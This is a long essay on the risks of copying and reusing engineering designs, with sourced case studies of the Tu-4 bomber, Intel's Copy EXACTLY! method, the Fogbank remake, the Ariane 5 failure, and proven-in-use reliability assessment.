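
The Soviet prototype weighed about 340 kg more than a B-29, a difference of less than 1 per cent. However, total weight is a weak test of whether two structures match. An overly heavy panel in the tail can offset an overly light one in the wing, leaving the total unchanged but the wing weaker than the original's.

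The bureau also had to reduce the official Soviet strength margins, which set how far a structure's strength must exceed the loads expected in service, because keeping them would have meant more redesign. The Tu-4 therefore fell short of the standard Soviet designers normally worked to. It wasn't necessarily weaker than the B-29, since the Soviet margins may have been stricter than the American ones. Part of the case for accepting it must have been that B-29s with nearly the same structure were holding together in service. That argument is weakest for the parts whose thickness or alloy had changed.

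Soviet laboratories had to identify each of the B-29's materials, and factories then had to adapt their standard methods to make them. Some of the alloys were new to Soviet industry, and plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially difficult.

A substitute material can match the original in one respect and fail in another, as happened with a Soviet jet engine from the same period. The Soviet Union bought the Rolls-Royce Derwent V in 1947 and copied it without a licence as the RD-500. Soviet engineers drew the parts and analysed the metals fairly quickly. But the original contained Nimonic 80, an alloy that stays strong at high temperature and also resists creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under a steady load. The Soviet substitute matched the alloy's high-temperature properties but did not resist creep. A brief strength test can miss that difference because creep takes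 time to develop.

### Soviet engines and guns

Other differences were deliberate. The B-29 used four Wright R-3350 engines, each with 18 cylinders and about 2,200 horsepower. Tupolev didn't have them copied, because a Soviet engine of similar size and power, the Shvetsov ASh-73TK, was nearly ready. Shvetsov's bureau had developed its larger engines from an older, nine-cylinder Wright engine that Soviet factories had built under licence since the 1930s. The ASh-73 also had 18 cylinders, but their total volume was about 6 per cent larger than the R-3350's. Its turbochargers, which compress the thin air at high altitude before it reaches the cylinders, were direct copies of the American ones.

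The engineers replaced the B-29's half-inch machine guns with Soviet 23 mm cannon, so they had to redesign the turrets. They also fitted a different radio, a newer American model from bombers that the United States had supplied under Lend-Lease. They had to change the set that identified the aircraft as friendly, because an exact copy would have identified the Tu-4 to American forces instead of Soviet ones.

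A part's complexity didn't predict whether Soviet industry could copy it. The B-29's remote-controlled electrical gun system let one gunner operate several turrets and used analogue computers to aim. Western observers thought Soviet industry couldn't copy it, but a team under I. I. Toropov did. Soviet factories couldn't make the tyres, however, so agents went abroad to buy them as war surplus. *An American in Moscow*, from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, notes a 1946 attempt to buy wheels and brakes as well.

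### Which faults came from the original

The B-29 went into combat before its makers had finished developing it, and its engines were notorious for catching fire. The Soviet engine, the ASh-73TK, also caught fire. Air & Space Forces Magazine traces some of the fires in both engines to the induction system, the passages that carry air and fuel to the cylinders. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, a report on a panel of historians and veterans, reports that the Soviets copied some of the B-29's flaws, citing the Soviet engine trouble. Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev Museum, told the panel that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones".

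The engine was the largest part of the aircraft that the Soviets had not copied, so the fires were not necessarily a fault inherited from the original. The copied turbochargers may have brought a fault with them, or both engines may have kept some weakness from their common Wright ancestor. The two teams may also have run into the same trouble separately, because both were rushing to get more than 2,000 horsepower out of a tightly packed, air-cooled engine. None of these sources traces a Soviet fire to a particular part, so there isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

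If the fault lay in a copied part, an American repair to that part should also have worked on the Tu-4, but the Soviets had to find their own remedy for any fault in Shvetsov's own design. They changed the engine repeatedly during production, strengthening the connecting rods, crankcase and pistons, improving the ignition, and later fitting a new type of exhaust valve.

The Tu-4 inherited a design that was still at an early stage of its development. Ingenium's article suggests that the Soviet engineers probably didn't know that the B-29s they had still suffered from many teething problems. Weapons and Warfare gives the early R-3350 engine a service life of only 15 hours, and says that *Ramp Tramp* got its name from its long stays on the ground for maintenance. (The article cites no source for either claim, but an American pilot on the museum panel remembered crews taking spare engines on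 flights.) A company copying an aircraft part in the United States today can look up the airworthiness directives issued for the original. Tupolev's bureau had no such list, and dismantling an aircraft doesn't reveal which of its parts the maker is about to replace.

Other troubles are easier to attribute to the copying. Smithsonian magazine reports that Soviet industry had enormous problems with the mechanism that moved the Tu-4's landing gear, and the gear kept failing in service. One of the first pilots to fly the plane, Rafael Kapreylan, couldn't extend the gear fully and had to land on the right main wheels. On another flight, hot air filled the pressurised cabin and nobody could get the air conditioning to work. The de-icing system also failed. The propellers sometimes ran out of control, but the B-29 had propeller trouble too, so this fault is as hard to attribute to the copying as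 the fires are.

The most alarming incident happened to the test pilot A. G. Vasil'chenko. One of his engines caught fire in flight, and he ordered his crew to jump. Nine of the eleven men on board had jumped by the time the fire went out, and he landed the aircraft safely.

### Twenty aircraft on trial

The Soviet government put twenty Tu-4s through state acceptance trials as they came off the production line, rather than accept the B-29's service record as proof that the copy was fit for use. Engine and propeller failures during testing led to further design changes.

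Copying the B-29 saved time, but it still took about two years to build a flying copy and another two to make it dependable. According to the website Nuclear Companion, the Kazan factory received its manufacturing drawings in April 1946, ten months after Stalin's order. The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, just within the two-year deadline. Flight tests continued through 1949, and the second part of Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* dates the first deliveries to 1948 and full operational service to the middle of 1949.

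Testing twenty aircraft, instead of one or two, was useful because the factory was as unproven as the design. Suppose that poor workmanship gives one aircraft in ten a defect serious enough to show up in the trials. With three aircraft, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27,

while with twenty it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. The extra aircraft did less to expose faults in the design, which all twenty shared. Soviet designers had particular reason to worry about workmanship. For decades, according to Smithsonian magazine, they had produced excellent prototypes and then watched the factories turn out worse aircraft, and the more complex the design, the more disappointing the result.

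Because the twenty trial aircraft came from the production line, the trials tested the factory's work as well as the bureau's. The twenty were also a better standard of comparison for later Tu-4s than the B-29 was, because they shared the later aircraft's drawings, metric sheet metal and Soviet engines, none of which the B-29 had. A fault found in the trials was therefore good evidence about the hundreds of Tu-4s that followed, at least until the next change to the engine.

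## Copying a production process: Intel's factories and the Fogbank material

A chipmaker that opens a second factory has a far better original to copy than the Tu-4's designers had, because the first factory is still running and its engineers can answer questions. Even so, Intel found for years that a process that worked well in one factory worked badly in the next. In the early 1990s it responded with a method called Copy EXACTLY!, under which a new factory reproduces the old one down to the bends in the pipes. In 2000, the US agency that maintains nuclear warheads set out to remake a classified material codenamed Fogbank. By then the factory that had made it was closed, and most of the people who knew how to make it had left.

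### Matching only the chips

A chip factory builds circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, by adding layers of material and etching patterns into them. The *yield* is the share of finished chips that work. The industry names each generation of the process after the rough size of its smallest features, which in a 0.8-micron process are about 0.8 thousandths of a millimetre across.

Intel developed each process on a research line and then transferred it to its production factories. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), an MIT thesis based on work at Intel, explains that the receiving factory used to choose its own equipment and techniques, as long as its output matched a list of physical and electrical measurements. Engineers saw the transfer as a chance to fix the process's shortcomings, but the yield dropped after the move and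 recovered only slowly. The company called this pattern the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield plotted against time. Chao and Splinter (1998), in *Intel Technology Journal Q4, 1998*, call the drop predictable and admit that competitors in the 1980s had higher yields and faster transfers.

Chris McDonald, an Intel manager who had helped start up new factories, gave the details in the same issue of the journal. At the 1.0-micron generation, the first production factory was new and matched the research line reasonably well. The second and third, which were already making other products, changed much of the process and equipment and kept their own working methods. They needed several months of special effort to catch up. At 0.8 micron, a chip reliability problem delayed a new factory's start-up by three months, and reaching equal yields took about a year.

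McDonald blames the growing complexity of the process. Factors that engineers could once ignore, such as barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water, had begun to change the result. In one case, the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect. An engineer comparing finished chips might see that something was wrong but would have no reason to suspect the hose.

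Two factories whose chips match when tested can also differ in ways that matter later. McDonald imagines an engineer asking whether a different pump, with fewer bends in its vacuum line, would be acceptable if the pressure stayed the same. He says no, because the two arrangements may give the same pressure under ideal conditions but behave differently as the equipment ages, when the surroundings change, or while the pressure is still settling.

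### Four levels of matching

Under Copy EXACTLY!, engineers copy everything that might affect the process or how people run it. They may deviate only if an exact copy is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive advantage. A European factory, for instance, must use a different mains voltage and frequency. Chao and Splinter's list of what Intel copied includes suppliers, plumbing, the clean room and training methods.

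The engineers then compare the new factory with the research line at four levels:

1. The physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows, temperatures, pressures and electrical power. Engineers copy the settings, but also whatever produces them, including pipe diameters, circuit-board versions and software.
2. The output of each step, such as the thickness, electrical resistance and composition of a film.
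3. Test structures, which are simple devices such as capacitors and winding metal tracks. Engineers make them in order to measure how well a group of steps works together.
4. The finished product.

Each level has its own statistical tests, and the engineers move to the next level only when the factory passes. If it fails, they have to find the cause and remove it. If they can't find one at that level, they recheck the previous level's inputs for something they missed.

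They may not simply adjust another setting until the numbers agree. Suppose a furnace runs slightly cool, so that an insulating film grows a tenth too slowly. For a film that grows steadily, the thickness is

h = r(T) × t,

where r is the growth rate at temperature T and t is the time in the furnace. An engineer could leave the wafers in for 111 minutes instead of 100, and the film would come out at the right thickness. But the furnace would still be too cool, and the wafers would have spent longer in it. Heat also moves the *dopants*, atoms that engineers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity, and 111 minutes at the lower temperature will not generally move them as far as 100 minutes at the right one. If nobody measures the dopants at that step, the factory passes with a hidden difference.

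Many combinations of temperature and time give the same thickness, but the original process used only one of them. The adjustment also removes the symptom that would have led someone to the faulty furnace. Intel's general reasoning, according to Fong, is that identical systems with identical inputs produce identical outputs. Different systems with different inputs may also produce matching outputs, but this becomes less likely as the number of inputs, outputs and interactions grows.

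### What the new factories showed

Intel first used the method at the 0.5-micron generation. According to McDonald, two new factories matched the research line's yield from the start, and all three then improved together. By the 0.25-micron generation, factories routinely had equal yields from the first trial wafers onward.

McDonald worked for Intel and had helped develop the method, so he had an interest in its success. Besides the method, each generation had new equipment and products, and Intel's staff had more experience of transfers each time. The comparison is also partly between new and established factories, because the two successes at 0.5 micron were new, while the slowest factories at 1.0 micron had been making something else. However, the factory with the delayed start-up at 0.8 micron was also new, and several good transfers in a row are hard to attribute to luck. The method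 probably helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other changes in these results.

These results also mostly concern yield, which measures common faults. A chip that works when it leaves the factory but fails three years later still counts towards the yield. McDonald says that reliability matched closely as well, but he gives no failure rates.

McDonald's best evidence for how the method helps is the way engineers traced a fault in the thin metal lines on 0.5-micron chips. Because the factory was nearly identical to the original, they only had to review the exceptions they had allowed and look for copying errors. They soon had two possible causes, and within a week a simple experiment on test wafers showed that somebody had made a typing mistake when entering a process recipe. He thinks finding the mistake would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

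That estimate is plausible, because the number of possible explanations grows much faster than the number of differences. If a fault arises only when two differences combine, engineers have one pair to test when there are two differences, and 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs when there are 50.

Customers who buy chips from a new factory typically want to test samples or inspect the production line first. McDonald reports that many of these concerns disappeared once they understood Intel's method, and that Intel could move products between its three factories without requalifying them, apart from checking the masks that carry the circuit patterns. These customers accepted the original factory's tests as evidence about the copies. They had more than a promise of exact copying to rely on, because Intel had also compared measurements of the original and new factories at four levels.

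### The price of staying identical

The main objection to strict copying is that it slows improvement. Chiang Shang-yi, a former joint chief operating officer of Intel's Taiwanese rival TSMC, raised this objection in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). In the passage Nenni quotes in *How TSMC Beat Intel*, Chiang agrees that copying greatly lowers risk. But he says that more efficient equipment would become available a year after a factory opened, and that TSMC would adopt it while Intel would not. TSMC's costs then fell below Intel's.

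Chiang also explains why Intel could afford this. It could sell a wafer of its processors for $20,000, whereas TSMC got about $4,000. A machine that saved $200 a wafer would therefore have saved 5 per cent of TSMC's price but only 1 per cent of Intel's. He was describing a competitor's factories, and copying is only one part of his explanation. Taipei Times (2022) reports that he also credited TSMC's culture, in which engineers would come in at two in the morning to repair a machine. An anonymous commenter below Nenni's post, who claims to have worked for one of Intel's suppliers, says the firm was still installing 2005 controller software in 2015, when the version number had gone from 10 to 21. This is weak evidence, but one would expect that kind of delay from exact copying.

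Copy EXACTLY! allowed engineers to make improvements if they introduced each change at the research line and the factories within a week of each other, or on an agreed schedule. Fong reports that Intel's review boards considered more than 75 proposals a week in 1998. A proposal needed the support of engineers from every site, and it had to be tested in an experiment if anyone doubted that it was harmless.

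Fong followed one of these proposals, which concerned a rack inside a furnace where the next batch of wafers could wait. The engineers wanted to classify the change as one that did not affect the wafers' surroundings, which would have shortened the review. A reviewer would not allow this without evidence that the waiting wafers did not collect dust. Intel had used such racks for two generations of the process, but the earlier approval papers contained no data on dust. The engineers then ran an experiment, in which wafers in the rack collected more particles than those outside it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the board accepted the result. The FAA criticised makers of engine parts for the same reasoning.

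McDonald says engineers should not use the method while they are developing a process, because they need freedom to try things. Chiang's account supports him by crediting Intel with being the first to adopt several major advances in transistor design. Once factories are in full production, McDonald wants them to stay matched but not necessarily identical at all times, so that one site can test an improvement before the others adopt it. He also warns against spending money to match things that have no effect on the process. This is sensible advice, but engineers need to know which things those are to follow it, and they would not have expected the cooling hose to matter so much.

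### Remaking Fogbank

In 2000 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed new Fogbank for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes what was left of the production process. NNSA had kept few records from the 1980s, when it last made the material for this warhead. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Production had stopped in the 1990s and the facilities were gone, except for a pilot plant that could make small quantities.

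The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, so NNSA could not explode a refurbished warhead to see whether it worked, and the case for new Fogbank had to rest partly on tests of the old material. In 2000, NNSA considered an easier and cheaper substitute, but it could not show conclusively with computer models that the substitute would perform the same way. The Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because of its record in nuclear tests. However, those tests used material from the old factory, so they were evidence for new Fogbank only if it matched the old in everything that had affected the results.

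Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had designed the warhead's nuclear components, described the remaking of Fogbank in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret Nobody Can*, which draws on that article, staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new facility that met modern health and safety requirements. The new process produced purer Fogbank, which did not work as intended because it contained too little of an impurity that turned out to be essential. NNSA then revised the process to make Fogbank as impure as the original, and recertified it in 2008.

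The people who rebuilt the process presumably did not know that the impurity mattered when they changed the amount. The original makers may not have known either. They did not need to, because their process left the impurity in anyway.

### Why it took an extra year

GAO looked mainly at how NNSA had managed the work. NNSA had recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks and had reasonably planned to build the new facility early, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute in case both failed. It then carried out little of the plan on time. The facility was due to start in March 2005, which would have left two years to perfect the process, but an unrealistic building schedule and disputes over safety rules delayed its opening by about a year. NNSA stopped funding work at the pilot plant after 2003 to spend the money on other warheads. It resumed the work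 in 2004 and learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but it did less than it had planned. It put off developing the substitute until 2007.

In March 2007, NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, including $22 million to fix Fogbank production, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

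Los Alamos's account of the impurity explains why the material failed, and the impurity was presumably behind the bad batches of 2007. GAO's account of the late facility explains why NNSA discovered the failure with so little time left to deal with it. GAO points out that the facility's delay and the programme's delay were almost exactly the same length. This suggests that an earlier start would have saved the whole year, but doesn't prove it, because nobody can say how long the engineers would have taken to find the cause. With better management, NNSA would have found the problem sooner, but it could not have known about the impurity in advance.

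NNSA disputed part of GAO's account. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe or lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. It attributed the problems to the normal difficulties of starting up a complex process, made worse by retirements. But Los Alamos, one of NNSA's own laboratories, titled its article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. The denial may be true if "recipe" means the written instructions, since staff had historical records to work from, but in early 2007 NNSA did not have everything it needed to make the material.

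The disagreement had political stakes. Some people used the Fogbank trouble to argue that the United States should design new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which wants eventual disarmament, concluded that the existing programmes were enough and that Fogbank had just needed more attention. Neither side had much reason to dwell on the possibility that a careful team with good records could have made the same mistake.

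### Copying what people know about

Intel's engineers could copy a detail that affected the result without knowing that it did, because they reproduced all the pipework, including any bend that mattered. NNSA's engineers had to work from records, and people record what they believe is important. If nobody noticed that a detail mattered, it will be missing from the records, and a team can follow them perfectly without discovering the omission. A developer who has to rebuild a neural network after losing its training data is in a similar position.

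Intel's approach differed from NNSA's in degree, since Intel didn't copy everything either. Its engineers had to decide what "might affect" the process, and they couldn't copy the weather at a site in a different climate. But they started from a working factory and had to justify anything they left out, while NNSA's engineers started from an empty site and had to justify anything they included. Intel's approach also produced a written list of the known differences, which is why its engineers found the mistyped recipe so quickly.

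NNSA's mistake was especially easy to make because purer material usually sounds better. Engineers expect to justify weakening a part, but they may not think of purifying a material as a change that needs testing. NNSA said several times in its statement that the new Fogbank is "as good as, if not better than" the original. When the evidence for a product comes from tests of an older version, an improvement needs the same scrutiny as any other change.

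Some check on the product caught the problem with the purer Fogbank before the material reached a finished warhead, even though nobody yet knew the cause. Testing for an effect can protect a copier who has missed its cause, as it did Intel's engineers when a film came out too thin or a metal line was faulty. But it can't help if the missed cause affects a property that nobody tests in the new product, perhaps because the original never had trouble with it.

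## The Ariane 5 guidance unit: unchanged software in a new rocket

Unlike NNSA's engineers, who changed the Fogbank process without realising that the change mattered, the makers of the guidance unit for Europe's Ariane 5 rocket changed almost nothing. They reused a unit already flying on Ariane 4, with practically the same software, and on 4 June 1996 it caused the loss of the first Ariane 5. About 30 seconds after lift-off from Kourou, in French Guiana, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) could explain the loss in detail because searchers found both guidance units in the swamp and savanna near the pad and investigators could read their memories.

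### A routine that had no purpose after lift-off

The guidance unit, called an inertial reference system, measures a rocket's movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Its computer turns the measurements into angles and velocities. Ariane 5's main computer used these to steer the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran on standby so that the main computer could switch to it if the first failed.

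Before launch, the unit has to align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. This calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless once the rocket moves. The alignment routine nevertheless kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. On earlier Arianes, this let the launch team restart a stopped countdown without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The routine ran that long because Ariane 4's units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and if the countdown then stopped, the ground equipment needed about 50 seconds to take back control. The launch team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it.

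On Ariane 5, flight mode began three seconds before the ignition command and lift-off came about seven seconds after it, so the routine was set to run for the first 40 seconds of flight. One of its results, the *horizontal bias*, depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software calculated it as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which has a much lower maximum of 32,767. At 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, the value was too large to convert. The routine would have stopped about ten seconds later.

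The standby unit failed first, shutting down its processor as its specification required after any error of this kind. About a twentieth of a second later the active unit shut down for the same reason, leaving the main computer with nothing to switch to. The main computer read the active unit's last output, which was diagnostic data, as flight data and swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore the boosters from the main stage.

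As with the generator control units on the 787, the second unit gave no protection against a fault that both shared. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a chance defect upsets one processor, it makes sense to turn it off and use the other. Here the rule turned off both units, though neither had a hardware defect. The board thought they could have kept sending their best estimates instead.

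### Why nobody had protected the conversion

The programmers had foreseen this kind of error and examined every operation that might cause it. They found seven variables that could overflow during conversion. Protecting a conversion takes processor time, and the project wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. The programmers protected four variables and left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Several of the companies involved agreed to this decision, but the code contained no explanation of it, and outside reviewers were unlikely to find one among so many documents.

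The partners kept the alignment routine so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they had thought it unwise to change something that worked well on Ariane 4. Intel's engineers copied pipe bends for much the same reason, and it is usually a good one. Deleting the routine would have changed tested software, and somebody would have had to show that the change was harmless. But Intel also made the new factory as much like the old one as it could, whereas Ariane 5 was supposed to fly differently from Ariane 4.

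### The tests that left out the trajectory

The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. The supplier's environmental tests were rigorous and went beyond what Ariane 5 required, but nobody tested the unit under a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. Although a laboratory cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration, engineers can feed the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable rotates it. The board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault.

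The second opportunity was in the simulations of complete flights, which engineers ran on the rocket's other electronics. They had planned to include the real guidance units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. The test electronics could not match the units' precision, and the simulator updated its signals every six milliseconds, while the units worked in one-millisecond steps. The engineers also wanted to rehearse breakdowns, which real units can't produce on request. They also considered the units fully qualified by the supplier's tests.

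The board accepted these arguments as technically valid. It still thought it risky to assume that the supplier's tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated such a critical unit for Ariane 5. The engineers running the simulations relied on the supplier's tests, and the supplier relied on a specification that omitted Ariane 5's trajectory. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the trajectory of flight 501, and it failed in the same way.

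### The same failure set, with different flights

In the failure-set model, a situation for this software is a whole flight. The failure set F includes every flight in which the horizontal bias passes 32,767 before the alignment routine stops. F was the same on both rockets because the software was the same, but Q, the share of uses in which each situation occurs, was different. Normal Ariane 5 flights were in this part of F and normal Ariane 4 flights were not, so the probability of failure from this fault rose from about zero to about one.

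A rough calculation shows how safe the conversion could have looked. According to the board, Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose that the horizontal bias grew steadily in proportion to that velocity, and that it reached the limit 30 seconds after lift-off on Ariane 5. On Ariane 4 it would have needed 5 × 30 = 150 seconds. By the time the routine stopped, after 40 seconds of flight, it would have reached only

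40 / 150 = 27 per cent

of the limit. The real trajectories were not this simple, but an engineer who saw a figure like that could reasonably have called it a large margin of safety.

A thousand more successful Ariane 4 launches would not have changed the chance of failure on Ariane 5. One simulated Ariane 5 flight would have been enough to find the fault, without thousands of hours of testing, because the fault was rare only on Ariane 4.

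### Would a written contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blame the engineers' reuse of a routine that carried no precise statement of what it required. They rule out incompetence and poor management, and they do not blame the original programmers, since the overflow could not happen on Ariane 4. Under *design by contract*, programmers write a routine's requirements into the code as conditions that a computer can check. For the horizontal bias, the condition would have been a single line setting a maximum value. They think this would probably have prevented the loss, mainly because any competent review team would have checked whether Ariane 5 stayed within the limit. They conclude that "reuse without a contract is sheer folly". Meyer had an interest in this conclusion because he designed Eiffel, a programming language with contracts built in.

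Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, doubted that a contract would have caught the fault. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), he points out that the programmers would have had to write the condition down correctly, even though they thought the overflow improbable. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to read it among many other conditions and compare it with a trajectory that the partners had deliberately left out of the specification.

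He also found mistakes in the sample contract. It checks a number that is already an integer, but the software failed while converting the number from floating point to integer, so it would never have reached the check. The contract also sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow too. Leaving such checks on during the flight could have made no difference by itself, because a broken contract raises an error and the specification required the unit to shut down after any error.

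Garlington preferred testing the whole system, which would have exposed the fault without any change to the code. Jézéquel replied that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington made it out to be. However, its answer to whether contracts would have saved the rocket was "probably yes", which is a fairly ambitious claim.

Garlington's weakest point is his doubt that anyone would have written the condition down. The programmers had already listed the horizontal bias among seven variables at risk, and under the contract they would only have had to record why they left it unprotected. His point about the missing trajectory is much stronger, since without it a reviewer has nothing to compare the limit with. Jézéquel and Meyer are a little generous to the original analysis. Its conclusion was right for Ariane 4, but the board found that nobody had fully worked out what values the variable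 could take after lift-off.

Ladkin, in a commentary for the University of Bielefeld (1998), called the loss a requirements error because the software met the requirements for Ariane 4, but nobody had carried the limit over into the requirements for Ariane 5. He therefore sided with Garlington on much of the argument, but he agreed with Jézéquel and Meyer that programmers should state such limits explicitly, where safety examiners will see them.

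The inquiry board recommended complete simulations with realistic data before every mission. It also wanted the unit's limits declared, which it said would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. A simulation can expose the problem even if nobody suspects the horizontal bias in advance. However, it covers only the trajectories that someone chooses to simulate, while a written limit would still be there for the next rocket.

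### When a service record counts as proof

Engineers who build chemical plants and power stations reuse components far more often than rocket designers do. Many follow IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, which grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Ladkin gives the limit as one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1, one in a million hours at level 2 and one in 100 million hours at level 4, the strictest.

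A plant owner may want to keep using a familiar instrument that nobody has assessed under the standard. The standard permits this if the instrument is *proven in use*, which means its service record shows it to be safe enough. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum requirements, which include a system for recording failures that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, the hours in use, a history of software revisions and evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable".

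Experts disagree about how strict the rule is. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) describe it in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* as requiring an identical system under identical conditions. Ladkin writes that the software part of the 2010 edition requires only "sufficiently similar" use. If he is right, an assessor applying that wording to Ariane 5 might well have passed the guidance unit, because it had the same software, did the same job and had never failed in this way. In Ladkin's example, an assessor approved the temperature sensor for the hotter plant because the plant's temperatures were still within the sensor's specification.

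Graydon (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, an exchange among safety engineers, described the proven-in-use argument as an analogy: a system worked in one situation, the next is like it, so the system will work there too. The conclusion holds only if the situations are alike in everything the system's success depends on. But an engineer who knew what those things were could check them directly and wouldn't need the analogy. The Ariane unit's success depended partly on a horizontal bias below 32,767, a condition that is easy to identify in hindsight. In the same exchange, Bishop (2013), chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote that showing two environments to be the same is "pretty tricky". He was not sure that anything could be claimed if they differed.

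Ladkin would replace "sufficiently similar" with three conditions from statistics: the same distribution of inputs, perfect detection of failures, and enough hours of operation. A German standards committee drafted new clauses along these lines. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, quotes Ladkin's announcement of the draft, which was meant to ensure that future use matches the recorded use in every relevant statistical property. Loebl had studied the question for the American nuclear regulator after a company argued that its software was fit for new reactors because it had run for decades without a failure.

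Even when a program receives the same visible inputs, it may occasionally respond differently. Part of the hardware's state is invisible to the program, and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, can introduce behaviour that the programmers did not write. Ladkin suggests treating the program as a Markov process, a model in which each state leads to the next with a fixed probability, and estimating those probabilities from long service records. He leaves open whether this would justify accepting a system sooner.

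His conditions can also put a careful supplier at a disadvantage. In the second half of his story, the sensor's supplier corrects the software and sells a hundred of the new version to plants as hot as the one where it failed. They collect half a million hours without a failure, which is enough for level 1. Another customer with the same conditions then asks for level 2. Half a million clean hours give a confidence of only

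1 − e^(−0.5) = 39 per cent

that the sensor fails less than once in a million hours. Reaching 95 per cent takes 3 million hours, or almost three more years with all hundred running continuously. The customer buys from a competitor with much poorer records, whose software an assessor has approved because its makers followed the standard's development procedures. The competitor has no better evidence of reliability, but its route to approval does not depend on a count of hours.

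### Carrying evidence from an old system to a new one

Requiring identical conditions makes most service records useless, because something has nearly always changed. Salako and colleagues consider this requirement too strict. They accept that a small change can drastically reduce reliability, but they say this is rare, so the old record should still count as some evidence, though it is difficult to work out how much.

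An earlier paper, *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020), covers cases where the system changes but its conditions of use stay the same, such as when a nuclear plant replaces its emergency shutdown system. The method requires only two beliefs from the assessor: a confidence of 1 − α that the old system fails on no more than a share p of demands, and a confidence of c that the new system is no worse than the old. Many combinations of failure rates fit these beliefs, and the calculation uses the one that is worst for the new system.

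The two doubts, α and 1 − c, may not overlap, so the chance that both beliefs are true could be as low as c − α. In the remaining cases, the worst possibility is that the new system always fails. Before any tests, its average chance of failure on a demand could therefore be as high as

1 − (c − α)(1 − p).

With p = 0.001, α = 0.01 and c = 0.9, this comes to 0.11. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure that the old system is very good, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, still can't rule out an average of one failure in nine demands. Passing tests soon lowers this figure, because a system that always fails would not pass even one.

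| Tests of the new system without a failure | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand | The same, if the old system also has a 50 per cent chance of being faultless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

In the middle column, the figure never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes. The assessor has expressed no belief that the old system is better than that, so in the worst case both systems are exactly at 0.001. The last column adds a belief that the old system may be faultless. This gives at least a 40 per cent chance (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) that both systems are faultless, and every successful test makes this more likely. But the added belief needs its own evidence, which is hard to find for complex software.

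The paper also warns against starting with the same beliefs about the new system as about the old one, and then updating them as test results come in. This shortcut can understate the new system's failure probability, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old. In one example, the old system is expected to fail about once in a thousand demands. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives the new system a failure probability of 0.000083, but the worst case is 0.000138. After 100,000 tests, the worst case is about three times the shortcut's figure.

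An improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. If the old design might have been terrible, the new one might be mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass many more tests before it fails. The shortcut is therefore unsafe even when the improvement is certain, and its error grows with the amount of testing.

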